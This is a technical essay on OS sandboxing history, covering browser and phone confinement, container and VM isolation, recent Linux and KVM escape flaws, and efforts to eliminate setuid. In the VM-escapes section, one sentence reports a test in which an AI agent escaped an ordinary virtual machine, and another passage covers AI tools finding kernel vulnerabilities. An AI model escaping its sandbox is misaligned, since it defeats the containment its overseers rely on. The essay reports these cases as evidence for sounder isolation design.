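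Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, describe the open-source browser that Chrome is built on. They did this work while employed by Google. Their design has two main parts:

- The browser kernel (not the operating system's kernel) acts for the user. It manages cookies, saved passwords, files and network connections.
- The rendering engine acts for the web. It reads pages, runs their scripts, decodes images and sends a finished picture back to the browser kernel.

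Each tab gets roughly one rendering process. On Windows, this process runs with a security token that causes almost every access check to fail, and it can't start other processes. The browser kernel uses a rendering process even for a site's icon. It downloads the icon, sends it to the rendering process for decoding and receives a plain bitmap, much as in Bernstein's example.

A page sometimes needs one of the user's files, such as an email attachment. The browser kernel displays the file-opening window itself, and choosing a file authorises the page's rendering process to upload it. Barth and colleagues compare this with an earlier browser built on object capabilities.

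To estimate how much the sandbox would help, they took every flaw that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008, and worked out where it would have been in Chromium:

| Part of Chromium | All flaws | Flaws that let an attacker run code |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering engine, inside the sandbox | 87 | 38 |
| Browser kernel, outside it | 33 | 11 |
| Unclear | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 129 | 54 |

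By this count the sandbox would have contained 38 of the 54 most serious flaws, or 70%. A larger sandbox wouldn't have contained many more, because 8 of the 11 flaws in the browser kernel came from passing unchecked values to the operating system, and some part of the browser has to make those requests.

Barth and colleagues acknowledge that counting flaws is a crude measure. Firefox, for example, often filed 20 or 30 bugs under one entry. Users still had to trust the browser kernel, which had about 700,000 lines of code, sixteen times as many as ring 0 of Multics.

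Two gaps were deliberate. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with the user's full rights because existing sites depended on them. And the sandbox protected the user's files from the web but didn't protect one site from another, so someone who took over a rendering process could obtain the cookies for every site and the passwords saved in the browser. These may be worth more than anything on the disk to a person who keeps their mail and money online. *"The Web/Local" Boundary Is Fuzzy* argues that the files weren't safe either once cloud services linked websites to the user's disk.

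Patches couldn't close the second gap, so Google built Site Isolation and turned it on for most desktop users in 2018. Chrome's *Secure Architecture* describes it as using the sandbox to separate websites from each other. Flash moved into a sandbox and was later discontinued.

Attackers have also escaped Chrome's sandbox through ordinary bugs. Vamosi's *Hacking the Chrome Sandbox* dates Chrome's first defeat at the Pwn2Own hacking contest to 2012, more than three years after its launch. Attackers have since used escapes against real targets, including one that Google patched in March 2025. Google treats escapes as security bugs and pays people who report them. Few programs face more attackers, yet the boundary between the web and the user's files has held up fairly well, with repairs. The original design left sites unprotected from one another because that protection was not among its goals.

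### Why phones could confine every app

A phone usually has one user, so Android's designers used Unix user IDs to separate apps instead of people. When someone installs an app, the system assigns it an ID and a directory that other apps can't open. The same permission bits that separated users at Bell Labs keep a game out of a banking app's files. To use the camera, contacts or location, an app has to go through a system service, which checks whether the app has permission. Users originally had to approve all of an app's permissions at installation, but since version 6 in 2015 they approve or deny sensitive ones when the app needs them.

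On iOS, apps from Apple's App Store all run under one account, called mobile, so user IDs don't separate them. Instead, the kernel enforces a sandbox that limits each app to its own directory and to approved services. Apps can get extra rights, called entitlements, but these are part of the app's signed code and the app can't add to them later.

Phones could sandbox apps mainly because they had no old software to break. Developers were writing new apps and had to accept the platform's rules to reach its customers. Most phone apps also don't need one another's files, whereas a desktop editor, compiler and backup program all work on the same ones. In June 2012, Apple began requiring a sandbox for new apps in the Mac App Store, but developers could still sell programs elsewhere without one, and many did. Most command-line tools also ran without one.

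Desktops also had a technical obstacle. Ordinary Unix users can't create accounts, so a mail program has no simple way to open a suspicious attachment under a temporary account. In *Making Linux Protection Mechanisms Egalitarian with UserFS*, Kim and Zeldovich set out to change this with a kernel module of less than 3,000 lines.

UserFS represents each user ID as a file. A program that creates an ID gets the right to use it, and can pass that right to another program as an open file. UserFS records which user is responsible for each new ID, so nobody can escape blame for an attack by creating one. When an ID is reused, UserFS disables any setuid programs left by its previous owner. Old data files are harder to deal with, so the previous owner has to delete them.

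Kim and Zeldovich adapted Chromium, a wiki and several other programs to use UserFS by changing tens to hundreds of lines in each. Their version of the wiki was immune to five of the six flaws found in it over several years. UserFS never became part of the Linux kernel, so there is no record of it under attack.

Apple and Google patch escapes from app confinement on phones as security bugs, and companies that sell spyware to governments have spent heavily on finding more. Most of the escapes relied on coding errors in the kernel or in system services, which updates could fix, but Android's shared storage was a design failure. For years, an app with permission to read it could read nearly everything other apps had saved there, and Google had to change the rules for all apps, starting with Android 10 in 2019. App confinement on phones has held up better than anything comparable on the desktop,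 but only for programs written to work within its limits.

### Limits from the system and limits from the program

For programs that nobody was going to split, developers could still restrict what the whole program did. The limits can come from a policy for the whole system or from the program itself:

| Mechanism | Who sets the limits | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| SELinux, on Linux | The system's policy | Every process and file has a label, and the policy lists which labels may interact |
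| AppArmor, on Linux | The system's policy | A profile for each chosen program lists the files and other resources it may use |
| Capsicum, on FreeBSD | The program | After start-up, the program gives up opening files by name and keeps only the descriptors it holds |
| pledge, on OpenBSD | The program | The program declares which kinds of operation it still needs, and the kernel normally kills it if it tries another |
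| unveil, on OpenBSD | The program | The program lists the files and directories it still needs, and the rest become invisible to it |

A system policy can confine a program whose author never thought about security, or one whose author is hostile, but it doesn't track what the program is doing. Provos and colleagues point out that such a policy can't detect whether someone has logged in to a server successfully. It has to allow everything that any logged-in user might need, and an attacker who takes over the server gets all of that too. A program, by contrast, can give up its own file access as soon as it has finished reading its settings. But these self-imposed limits depend on the author's intentions, so they don't restrain a program that never sets any.

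SELinux came from the US National Security Agency and became part of the main Linux kernel in 2003. In 2004 the Fedora project tried a strict policy for every program, but the policy broke so much that the finished release came with SELinux off. The next release turned it on with a "targeted" policy that confined selected network services and left the programs people start themselves almost unrestricted. Even so, switching SELinux off became standard advice for administrators whose software didn't work, and some vendors put it in their installation instructions. AppArmor, which Ubuntu turns on by default, causes fewer complaints, partly because a program without a profile runs as it would without AppArmor.

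Android has used SELinux to confine every process since version 5 in 2014, and users can't normally turn it off. This is the same mechanism that server administrators disable. The difference is that Google and the phone makers write the policy, choose the system software and test them together, while a server administrator has to make someone else's policy work with someone else's programs.

OpenBSD's developers had the same advantage with pledge, because they maintain the kernel together with the programs that come with it. By the first release to include pledge, in 2016, they had added it to most of those programs, often with only a few lines each. No system setting turns it off. Unveil followed in 2018. Capsicum is stricter and takes more work, because a program has to open everything it will need before it is restricted, or ask a helper for it. FreeBSD uses Capsicum in several of its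 own tools, but few outside developers adopted it, and a Linux version never made it into the main kernel.

SELinux has not held up on servers. Its rules mostly work when they are on, but so many people turned them off that the fault must be in the design, which no code patch would fix. Saltzer and Schroeder included psychological acceptability among their principles to prevent this kind of failure. On Android, SELinux has held up. AppArmor has lasted better than SELinux on ordinary Linux machines, but it leaves most programs unconfined. Capsicum and pledge have had few serious failures, and their developers fix the ones they hear about. But FreeBSD and OpenBSD have so few desktop users that this record is weaker evidence than the longer list of repaired bugs in Chrome or Android.

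## Containers, virtual machines and the shared kernel, 1979 to 2026

A browser's rendering process may be unable to open any files, but it still has to request memory from the kernel. Requests to the kernel are called system calls, and a bug in how the kernel handles one can remove every limit on the process. The same kernel also serves everything else on the machine. Containers confine groups of programs but leave them on that shared kernel, whereas virtual machines give them a separate one.

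### From chroot to jails

Version 7 of Unix, released in 1979, had a system call named chroot that changes which directory a process treats as the top of the file system. The process can then no longer name files outside that directory. Developers used it to build and test system software without disturbing the machine they were working on. Chroot was not designed as a security boundary, and the Linux manual still warns against using it as one.

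A process confined by chroot keeps its user ID and open files, and shares the network and the list of processes with the rest of the system. If it runs as root, it can escape. Chroot is more useful when the program also gives up its privileges, as OpenSSH's child process does.

FreeBSD introduced jails in 2000 to confine root as well. Poul-Henning Kamp wrote them for a web-hosting company whose customers wanted root on their own part of a shared machine. Each jail has its own directory tree and network address, and its processes can't see or stop those outside. Root in a jail can manage the jail's files and accounts, but most of root's other powers, such as loading code into the kernel, are blocked unless FreeBSD's developers have decided they are safe. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's recommendation of fail-safe defaults, but every jail on the machine still depends on one kernel.

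### What makes up a Linux container

A Linux container is a combination of several kernel features rather than a single one. Tools such as Docker, which came out in 2013, create containers using features that developers had added to the kernel over the previous decade.

Namespaces give a group of processes a private copy of something the kernel otherwise shares. Linux has eight kinds, for mounted file systems, process numbers, network interfaces, user IDs, host names, messages between processes, clocks and control groups. A process in its own process namespace can't stop the host's processes because it has no numbers for them. Chroot hides files in much the same way, and namespaces extend this to most of what a process can name.

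Control groups limit how much processor time, memory and disk traffic a group of processes can use. They stop one container from starving the others but don't limit which files it can read.

Seccomp lets a process give up system calls. The first version, in 2005, left a process with only four. Since 2012 a program has been able to install a filter that the kernel runs before each call. The filter can check which call the process is making and the values it passes, but it can't follow an address to read a file name stored in memory. If it could, the process might change the name after the check, the same race that attackers exploited in many setuid programs. Seccomp can therefore forbid opening files altogether, but it can't allow access to one folder while forbidding access to another.

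According to *BEACON* (2025), Docker's default filter blocks only 44 of more than 300 system calls, and a container gets 14 Linux capabilities by default. Docker's developers can't know which program a container will run, so the defaults have to suit nearly all programs.

The programs that set up containers also have bugs. In November 2025, CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) described three flaws in runc, which Docker, Podman and Kubernetes use to start containers. Each let a specially configured container write to kernel control files that runc was supposed to protect. Amazon Web Services responded in *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) that it "does not consider containers a security boundary" and doesn't use them to separate its customers.

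### The argument over user namespaces

A user namespace gives a process its own set of user IDs, so the process can be root inside it while the rest of the machine treats it as an ordinary user. *Minimizing privilege for building HPC containers* (2021) sorts containers by how they use this feature:

| Who sets the container up | Who root inside it is on the host | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root, without a user namespace | Root | Docker |
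| An ordinary user, with help from a privileged program | Usually an ordinary user | Podman in its "rootless" mode |
| An ordinary user alone | The person who started it | Charliecloud, a tool for supercomputers |

Since 2013 the Linux kernel has been able to let ordinary users create user namespaces, and inside one they can create other kinds of namespace. They can therefore confine a program without an administrator's help, which was the goal of Kim and Zeldovich's UserFS. Chrome's sandbox on Linux works this way. Where a system forbids ordinary users from creating user namespaces, Chrome has to fall back on a setuid helper that runs as root, which brings back the older risk of setuid programs.

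The objection to user namespaces is that root inside one can use kernel functions that ordinary users can't, such as those that set up a private network. Programmers wrote much of the code for these functions when only real root could reach it. *Surviving the surge of new Linux LPE* (Huon, 2026) points out that any user can now reach flaws in that code. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) lists three such flaws, from 2022, 2023 and 2024. Debian kept user namespaces off for ordinary users until 2021, and Ubuntu now uses AppArmor to restrict which programs may use them.

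I think both sides have a point, but about different programs.

The tool that builds a sandbox needs to create a user namespace, but the program inside rarely does. The tool can create one and then use seccomp to stop the program from creating more. Docker's default filter does this, so Chrome's own sandbox often fails inside a container, and people commonly run Chrome without it.

### What a confined program can reach

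A program in a container makes its system calls directly to the host's kernel. It can therefore trigger any kernel flaw that an ordinary program can, unless the seccomp filter blocks the required call.

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between a container and the host's kernel. The Sentry is an ordinary process written in Go, a language that prevents most of the memory errors common in C. It manages files, memory and network connections itself, and uses the host's network only to carry packets. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) explains how this design contained a flaw in Linux's network code. Even if the Sentry had contained the same flaw, an attacker would have taken over only the Sentry, which is restricted by a seccomp filter. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that this filter allows 84 system calls. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under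 gVisor, and some programs don't run at all.

A full virtual machine runs a complete guest kernel, and the processor's hardware keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's. Control passes to the host only when the guest does something the hardware can't handle alone. On Linux, a part of the host's kernel called KVM deals with these events, often by passing them to a program such as QEMU, which imitates disks, network cards and screens. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the "gold standard of workload isolation", but list their memory use and the second kernel's start-up as drawbacks.

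Emulating hardware takes a lot of code, some of it for devices that nobody has sold in decades. *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, R and Nath, 2026) cites escapes through QEMU's emulation of an old graphics card and an old network card. It also reports that one testing tool found 35 previously unknown flaws in QEMU and its competitor VirtualBox.

MicroVMs leave out most of those devices. *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (Jain, 2020) reports that Amazon's Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of Rust. Firecracker's developers claim that it starts a guest program within 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory. Its seccomp filter allows 55 system calls. A companion program, the jailer, confines the Firecracker process in case somebody escapes the guest.

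| Design | Kernel that answers the program | Host code the program can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | The host's kernel, except for calls that seccomp blocks |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry, which may make 84 kinds of system call |
| Full virtual machine | The guest's own | KVM and many imitated devices |
| Firecracker | The guest's own | KVM and a few imitated devices, in a process that may make 55 kinds of system call |

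*A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) reports measurements that seem to contradict this table. Firecracker called host kernel functions more often than any other platform tested, and gVisor's count was high compared with ordinary containers. Evidently, a small program can still make heavy use of the host's kernel. But the paper acknowledges that its measure doesn't account for defence in depth. An attacker in a container can choose which system calls to make, whereas an attacker in Firecracker must take over Firecracker first.

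### How rare virtual machine escapes have been

Flaws that let an attacker escape a virtual machine have always existed, but they have been much rarer than flaws that turn an ordinary user into root. In 2015 researchers disclosed VENOM, an eleven-year-old flaw in QEMU's emulated floppy disk controller. The flaw was present even in virtual machines with no floppy drive. In March 2025 Broadcom patched flaws in VMware's products that attackers were already exploiting.

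Several more flaws came to light in 2026, this time in KVM itself. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim published ITScape, the first public escape from KVM on ARM processors, in June and Januscape in July. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw behind Januscape had gone unnoticed for about 16 years. KVM keeps records that match the guest's memory to the host's. When looking for a record to reuse, it compared addresses but not record types, so it sometimes chose the wrong one. The fix compares the types as well.

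Januscape affects only hosts that let guests run virtual machines of their own, and the attacker needs root in the guest. Google paid $250,000 for it, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026), and the size of the reward suggests that Google considers such flaws hard to find. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reports no known attacks using it as of 8 July. The old part of KVM that contains Januscape had another flaw that needed a patch in May, and GajShield's *New Zapscape KVM flaw could let privileged L1 guest code escape* describes a third. Finding three flaws in the same part of KVM suggests that few people had looked there before.

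Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that, in a test, an AI agent escaped from an ordinary virtual machine but not from Firecracker.

Firecracker has had flaws too. In January 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the jailer that could let somebody overwrite files on the host. In April, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) described a memory error that might let root in a guest run code on the host. Exploiting it required an optional feature that is off by default and other unusual settings, and no AWS service was affected. Both were coding errors that Amazon treated as security bugs.

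### Qubes OS

Qubes OS, first released in 2012, lets desktop users keep work, banking and suspicious attachments in separate virtual machines, called qubes, which run on the Xen hypervisor. The network card and USB devices have their own qubes. A privileged virtual machine, dom0, draws the desktop and has no network connection. An attacker who takes over the mail program gets the contents of one qube.

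Qubes doesn't rely on any protection inside a qube, where programs can generally become root without a password, so a flaw that weakens only that protection doesn't affect its security. Qubes OS's *XSAs released on 2026-01-27* (2026) lists one such flaw in Xen, which weakened isolation only within a virtual machine. Another Xen flaw on the list didn't affect Qubes's security because Qubes builds Xen without the feature that contained it.

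The boundary between qubes has failed as well. In July 2026, Qubes OS's *QSB-116* (2026) announced a Xen flaw that affected every Qubes system and might let a malicious qube compromise the whole machine. Xen could check permission for one page of memory and then copy a different one, an error similar to the old check-then-use mistake. A month later, *QSB-118* (2026) announced a flaw in a dom0 package that also affected all releases, and updates fixed both flaws.

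On the Qubes forum, one user dated the last comparable Xen flaw to 2016. Another asked whether Xen had few such flaws or whether few people were looking for them. Critics asked the same about Multics, which ran at 80 sites. The objection is weaker for Xen because, although Qubes has a small following, Xen also ran Amazon's cloud for years, which gave attackers good reason to study it.

### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

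On 29 April 2026 the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let an ordinary user become root on nearly every major distribution. Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, a pair of related flaws, on 7 May. All three flaws let a program change the kernel's in-memory copy of a file that the program was only allowed to read.

Copy Fail dates from 2017, when developers made some of the kernel's cryptographic code faster by having it reuse memory instead of copying data. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) attributes the flaw to several reasonable changes that interacted badly, much like two of the flaws that Karger and Schell found in Multics. Kernel developers fixed it by undoing the 2017 change.

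The kernel keeps a single in-memory copy of a file for the whole machine, so a program in one container could affect the others and the host. The various protections fared as follows:

| Protection | Copy Fail | Dirty Frag |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | No barrier | No barrier |
| Default seccomp filter | No barrier | Blocked one of the two flaws |
| A kernel without the affected feature | Blocked it | Blocked it |
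| gVisor | Host unaffected | Host unaffected |
| A separate guest kernel, as in Firecracker | Host unaffected | Host unaffected |

The seccomp results come from Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* (2026) and Google Cloud's *GKE* (2026) security bulletins. The filter stopped one Dirty Frag flaw because that flaw required a new user namespace. E2B and Daytona both sell sandboxes for AI agents. E2B uses Firecracker and was unaffected by Copy Fail, according to *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (Srnka, 2026). Daytona's *Security Update* (2026) explains how Copy Fail affected its infrastructure.

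Theori found Copy Fail with an AI tool. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* reports that the tool, given a single prompt, scanned the kernel's cryptographic code in about an hour. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had already used Claude Code to find five kernel flaws, one of them 23 years old. Kernel maintainers told Carlini that their security lists now receive five to ten valid AI-assisted reports a day.

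Copy Fail survived almost nine years in code that specialists had reviewed, then turned up in an hour of scanning, which weakens the case for trusting old code. Years without a known break-in are still evidence, but mostly of what people could find when searching was slow and expensive. The flaws that AI tools find will also get patched, so the kernel may end up safer, though the period before then could be risky.

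Attackers can use the same tools to work out a flaw from its published fix, which makes slow updates more dangerous. The fix for Copy Fail entered the main kernel on 1 April, but most distributions still had no fix ready when Theori published the flaw four weeks later, according to Docker. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) passed on reports of real attacks the next day. Dirty Frag became public before any fix existed, because the agreement to keep it secret had broken down.

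### Separate kernels or fewer features

In its bulletins, Google advises customers to use its gVisor-based sandbox rather than rely on containers as a security boundary, because container breakouts "are very common". Google has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells the sandbox, but Amazon also refuses to separate customers with containers.

Huon disagrees that shared kernels are hopeless and argues that ordinary hardening would have stopped most of the recent attacks. Linux ships with hundreds of optional modules and loads each one when a program requests it. Few machines need the modules that contain the Copy Fail and Dirty Frag flaws. An administrator can let a machine start up and load the modules it uses, then block it from loading any more. Huon also lets only administrators run the setuid programs that switch users, which would have stopped the published Copy Fail attack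 without fixing the flaw.

Google's own server version of Linux was not affected by one of the Dirty Frag flaws because its developers had left the module out. But an administrator has to remove features before anyone knows which ones are dangerous. Those who blocked only Copy Fail's module were still exposed to Dirty Frag a week later, just as telnetd's developers kept finding another variable to remove. Allowing only the modules a machine needs avoids that problem and works well on a server with one job. It is harder on a developer's laptop, because the owner may plug in a new device or join a new kind of network at any time. Huon warns that the error messages caused by a blocked module can be misleading.

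Docker had a similar difficulty when its first change to the default filter, meant to block the feature behind Copy Fail, broke 32-bit programs. Extra layers can also introduce flaws. Earlier in 2026, Qualys reported flaws in AppArmor that an attacker could exploit by using a setuid program as a confused deputy.

A separate kernel isn't enough by itself either. In June 2026 Google warned of flaws in containerd, a program that prepares containers on the host. Google's gVisor sandbox gave no protection, because containerd does this work before the sandbox starts. Removing features helps hypervisors as much as kernels. Turning off nested virtual machines blocks Januscape, and Firecracker's default settings avoided its April flaw.

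A separate kernel should be the first defense against code that may be hostile. It stopped Copy Fail and Dirty Frag without anyone having to predict which part of Linux would fail, whereas hardening stopped them only where someone had guessed correctly. A container with a good filter is still useful against mistakes.

Developers who use Docker Desktop on a Mac or Windows laptop get a separate kernel without choosing one, because its containers need a Linux kernel and so run in a Linux virtual machine. A program that exploited Copy Fail in one of those containers would become root in the virtual machine, whereas on a Linux laptop running Docker directly it would become root on the laptop. But on a Mac, Docker Desktop also shares the user's home folder with the virtual machine by default, and the separate kernel doesn't protect the files in it.

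## Removing setuid from Linux, 2012 to 2026

Huon leaves setuid programs on the machine but lets only administrators run the ones that switch users. Other Linux developers want to remove setuid programs altogether. Ordinary users would then need another way to change a password, mount a USB stick or run a command as root. Capabilities, which Linux has had since 1999, are a possible substitute.

### Why Linux capabilities helped less than hoped

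An administrator can attach capabilities to a program file so that the program starts with only those pieces of root's power. The ping program, which tests whether another computer responds, needs one capability to build its own network packets. An attacker who takes over ping can then forge packets but can't change root's files.

Much of root's power ended up in a single capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN. In *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, Kerrisk (2012) counted the capability checks in the Linux 3.2 source code and found that 451 of 1,167, or over 38%, were for that capability. Excluding device drivers and code for less common processors, the share was 30%, up from 16% when capabilities first appeared. Kerrisk repeated the full count in a 2019 comment on the LWN article and got just over 45%.

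Kerrisk called CAP_SYS_ADMIN "the new root" because a program that holds it has several ways to get all the other capabilities. For example, it lets the program mount file systems, which is enough to replace the system's own files. Privileged programs are also most likely to need this capability, because so many operations require it.

CAP_SYS_ADMIN came to cover so many powers without anyone planning it. Kernel developers who add a privileged feature have to pick a capability from a long list with little guidance, and they often pick this one because the feature is probably for system administrators. Developers have since moved some of its powers into new capabilities, but a reader of Kerrisk's article gave a good reason for still putting new features under it. If developers add a new power to a narrower capability, every container that already holds that capability gains the power at the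 next kernel update, whereas administrators already know that CAP_SYS_ADMIN amounts to root.

*Decap* (Hasan, Ghavamnia and Polychronakis, 2022) found 201 setuid programs in Ubuntu's April 2018 release, only seven of which had switched to capabilities by October 2021. This may be partly because nobody had a reliable list of which system calls need which capability. Hasan and colleagues compiled one and built a tool that works out which capabilities a program needs from the system calls it might make. By this estimate, 69% of the programs could run without CAP_SYS_ADMIN, but only half could run with fewer than 16 capabilities.

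A program with capabilities still has more rights than the person who starts it, so it has to guard against that person just as a setuid program does. The SUSE Security Team (2026), which reviews privileged programs before they enter SUSE's Linux distributions, says capabilities and setuid work "much the same". A review posted on Openwall (2024) found that the helper programs of one login service could still lead to root access after their developers replaced setuid with capabilities.

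Capabilities limit the damage in some cases. Cacti-spine's developers suggest running the network monitoring tool as setuid root. SUSE's reviewers found that it handled its arguments carelessly, so they allowed it only the capability for building packets.

### Protego: moving the rules into the kernel

In *Practical Techniques to Obviate Setuid-to-Root Binaries* (2014), Jain, Tsai and colleagues argue that capabilities divide root's power in a way that doesn't match what ordinary users need. For instance, one capability lets a program change the machine's network routes, but the administrator may want to let any user add a route only if it doesn't conflict with an existing one. The kernel can't express that rule, so it requires the broad capability and relies on a setuid program to apply the rule correctly.

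Jain and colleagues used installation statistics from more than 2.6 million Debian and Ubuntu computers to find the 28 most common setuid-to-root programs. About 89.5% of the computers had no others. Eight system calls accounted for most of the programs' need for root. Nearly all of these calls were decades old and had well-understood rules. Protego is a modified version of Linux that enforces those rules in the kernel.

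Their main example is mount, the program that attaches a disk's files to the directory tree. Ordinary users can't be free to attach anything anywhere, because they could cover the system's configuration with their own. But an administrator may want to let them use the CD drive, and can mark it as available to users in a configuration file. Suppose that a user named Alice then asks for the CD:

| | Ordinary Linux | Protego |
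|---|---|---|
| Before the request | The administrator's rule is only in the configuration file | A trusted background program has copied the rule into the kernel |
| Rights that mount starts with | Root's | Alice's |
| What compares the request with the rule | Mount | The kernel |
| What the kernel requires | CAP_SYS_ADMIN | A permitted device, location and options |
| What a bug in mount could give Alice | Control of the machine | Nothing she didn't already have |

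The kernel no longer cares which program makes the request, so Alice could even write her own version of mount.

Protego treats the other programs similarly. It lets any user build network packets but filters out unsafe ones before they leave. It also stores each user's password-file entry in a separate file that the user owns, so ordinary permission bits are enough to control access. For older software, a background program copies changes into the shared file. It must stop users from giving themselves root's user ID, so it remains part of the trusted computing base.

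Sudo, which lets authorised users run commands as root or another user, was harder. On ordinary Linux, it has root's rights before it has checked anything. Protego's kernel checks the administrator's rules and asks for a password before changing the user ID. If a rule allows only one command, the kernel waits to make the change until sudo starts that command.

The changes added or altered 715 lines of kernel code. Including those lines, the background program and a separate program for checking passwords, Protego has about 2,300 lines of new trusted code, but 15,047 lines of existing programs no longer run as root. Jain and colleagues give the net reduction in trusted code as 12,717 lines in their summary and 12,732 in their detailed count. The largest slowdown they measured was 7.4%, in a test of network delay, and compiling the Linux kernel took 1.4% longer.

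They also examined 618 recorded vulnerabilities in the 28 programs. Forty had given attackers root, and all 40 were in code that has no special rights under Protego. This is good evidence about the programs' past bugs, but it comes from analysing the flaws rather than rerunning the attacks, and it doesn't cover bugs in Protego's own code. A mistake in the kernel could be worse than one in mount, but Protego's core rules are only 200 lines long.

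The study leaves out services that already run as root and bugs in the kernel's system calls. It also leaves 91 less common setuid programs untested. Based on the programs' documentation, Jain and colleagues expected 77 of them to need only adjustments to Protego's existing rules. The other 14 needed something new, such as a rule for the special device that VirtualBox uses to run virtual machines. Two of the programs they studied have to read secrets, such as the computer's private SSH key, so Protego still has to trust those programs with the files.

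Developers may also still need setuid for new kernel features while they learn which uses are safe, because they can change a setuid program faster than the kernel. Linux never adopted Protego, so Protego, like UserFS, has no record against real attacks.

### A flag that no process can clear

Linux 3.5, released in 2012, added no_new_privs, a flag that stops a program from starting with rights its parent didn't have. Any process can set the flag, every process it starts inherits it, and no process can clear it. A setuid program started under the flag still runs, but with its caller's rights, and the kernel ignores any capabilities attached to the file.

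The no_new_privs flag lets ordinary users build sandboxes safely. A seccomp filter, which blocks chosen system calls, stays in force when a process starts another program. Without the flag, a user could put a filter on a setuid program and block the call it uses to give up root. If the program didn't detect the failure, it would keep running as root, much as Sendmail did when its first attempt to drop root failed. The kernel therefore lets ordinary users install a filter only after they have set no_new_privs. The filter can then disrupt only programs that have no more rights than the user.

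A sandbox that sets the flag also stops the program inside it from using sudo, even if the user has just typed a password in the same terminal and sudo wouldn't ask again. But the Linux kernel documentation warns that the flag covers only rights gained by starting a program. A process that already has root's power keeps it, and any process can still receive an open file from another or ask a service running as root to act on its behalf. The sandbox therefore has to block access to such services separately.

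### Two flaws in sudo

In June 2025 sudo's developers fixed two flaws that could let a local user become root. According to FreeBSD's notice, one involved rules that allow a user to run commands on a different computer. An option for naming that computer worked where it shouldn't have, so permission meant for one machine could apply on another.

Users could exploit the more serious flaw without any permission in sudo's rules. It involved an option for running a command with a different directory as the top of the file system. Sudo's maintainer, Todd Miller, traces the flaw in *CVE-2025-32463* (2025) to a change in version 1.9.14 that made sudo use the caller's chosen directory when looking up file locations. The kernel doesn't let ordinary users change the top directory, but sudo ran as root and changed it for them, which made it a confused deputy.

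Version 1.9.17p1 fixed both flaws, and sudo's developers plan to remove the directory option. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of CVE-2025-32463 in the Sudo Command-line Utility* relayed reports that attackers were exploiting the second flaw.

### Does run0 only move the trust?

Systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, added a sudo alternative called run0 in version 256, released in 2024. Run0 has no special rights. It asks systemd, which already runs as root, to start the command, and a service called polkit checks whether the user may do so. The command runs as a child of systemd rather than of the user's shell. Because no program gains rights when it starts, run0 works even where no_new_privs has disabled sudo.

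The main objection to replacing setuid programs with root services, as Sam Varshavchik argued in a January 2022 exchange, is that a bug would be just as exploitable in a service that received the same arguments. Poettering (2022), systemd's lead developer, replied, much as zblaxell had in 2014, that the caller of a service controls only the message it sends, while the caller of a setuid program also arranges the state in which the program starts. Varshavchik thought that clearing the environment variables and closing the open files would stop most attacks, but Poettering answered that no such clean-up stays complete.

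PwnKit supports Poettering's point about inherited state. But telnetd and needrestart trusted environment variables set by outsiders even though neither was a setuid program, so a service can make the same mistake if it accepts too much. The sudo flaws of 2025 fit Varshavchik's argument better, because both involved options that the user passed openly, and a service offering the same options could have mishandled them too.

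SUSE's reviews show how much care services need. In a test version of GNOME's remote desktop software, a service identified its callers by process number, but another process could later receive the same number, so one user might have been able to intercept another's smart card PIN. GNOME's developers learned of the problem before the final release. An earlier report from the SUSE Security Team (2026) mentions a flaw in a systemd service that could have given local users root. systemd's developers fixed it before release. SUSE now reviews every new service that uses Varlink, the protocol systemd uses for many requests to services.

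A clean environment can also cause confusion. In the comments on *Systemd heads for a big round-number release* (Alden, 2024), one reader pointed out that a user inside a container might ask a service to delete a file, and the service might delete a different file with the same name outside the container. Another replied that this is a trade-off, since a service has to copy enough of the user's environment while a setuid program has to ignore enough of it. The service approach is probably safer, because forgetting to copy something usually causes a visible fault.

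Capsudo, an alternative announced in 2025, uses several small services instead of having systemd handle every request (nickodell, 2025, *run0 vs capsudo*). Ordinary file permissions determine who can contact each service.

### Switching setuid off

If systemd sets the no_new_privs flag when the computer starts, every process inherits it and no setuid program works as intended. In *security enhancement*, lnussel (2020) proposed that openSUSE MicroOS, a small system mainly for running containers, ship without setuid programs. Thorsten Kukuk of SUSE has since led the work on making the flag the default. He had a trial version running on MicroOS, including containers started by ordinary users, before turning to full desktops.

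openSUSE's *File README of Package enable-no_new_privs* lists what people have to replace. Run0 takes over from sudo, su and pkexec, systemd's timers take over scheduled jobs from cron, and a new module checks passwords at login. In October 2026 Kukuk (2026), in *Making NoNewPrivs the default*, reported that this already worked without problems for many uses, but that some cases still failed.

Grimmauld, in *SUID-less NixOS / NoNewPrivileges*, describes the remaining difficulties on NixOS, another Linux distribution whose developers are working on the same change:

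| Task | Replacement | What still gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Running a command as root | Run0 | Scripts that expect sudo's exact options |
| Letting desktop programs request root | Run0 | Too much software still calls pkexec |
| Logging in and changing passwords | Kukuk's new services | Probably not mature enough for everyday use |
| Mounting ordinary disks | The udisks service | It covers only part of what mount allows |
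| Mounting file systems that a program supplies (FUSE) | None yet | Flatpak, which installs desktop apps, depends on the setuid helper |

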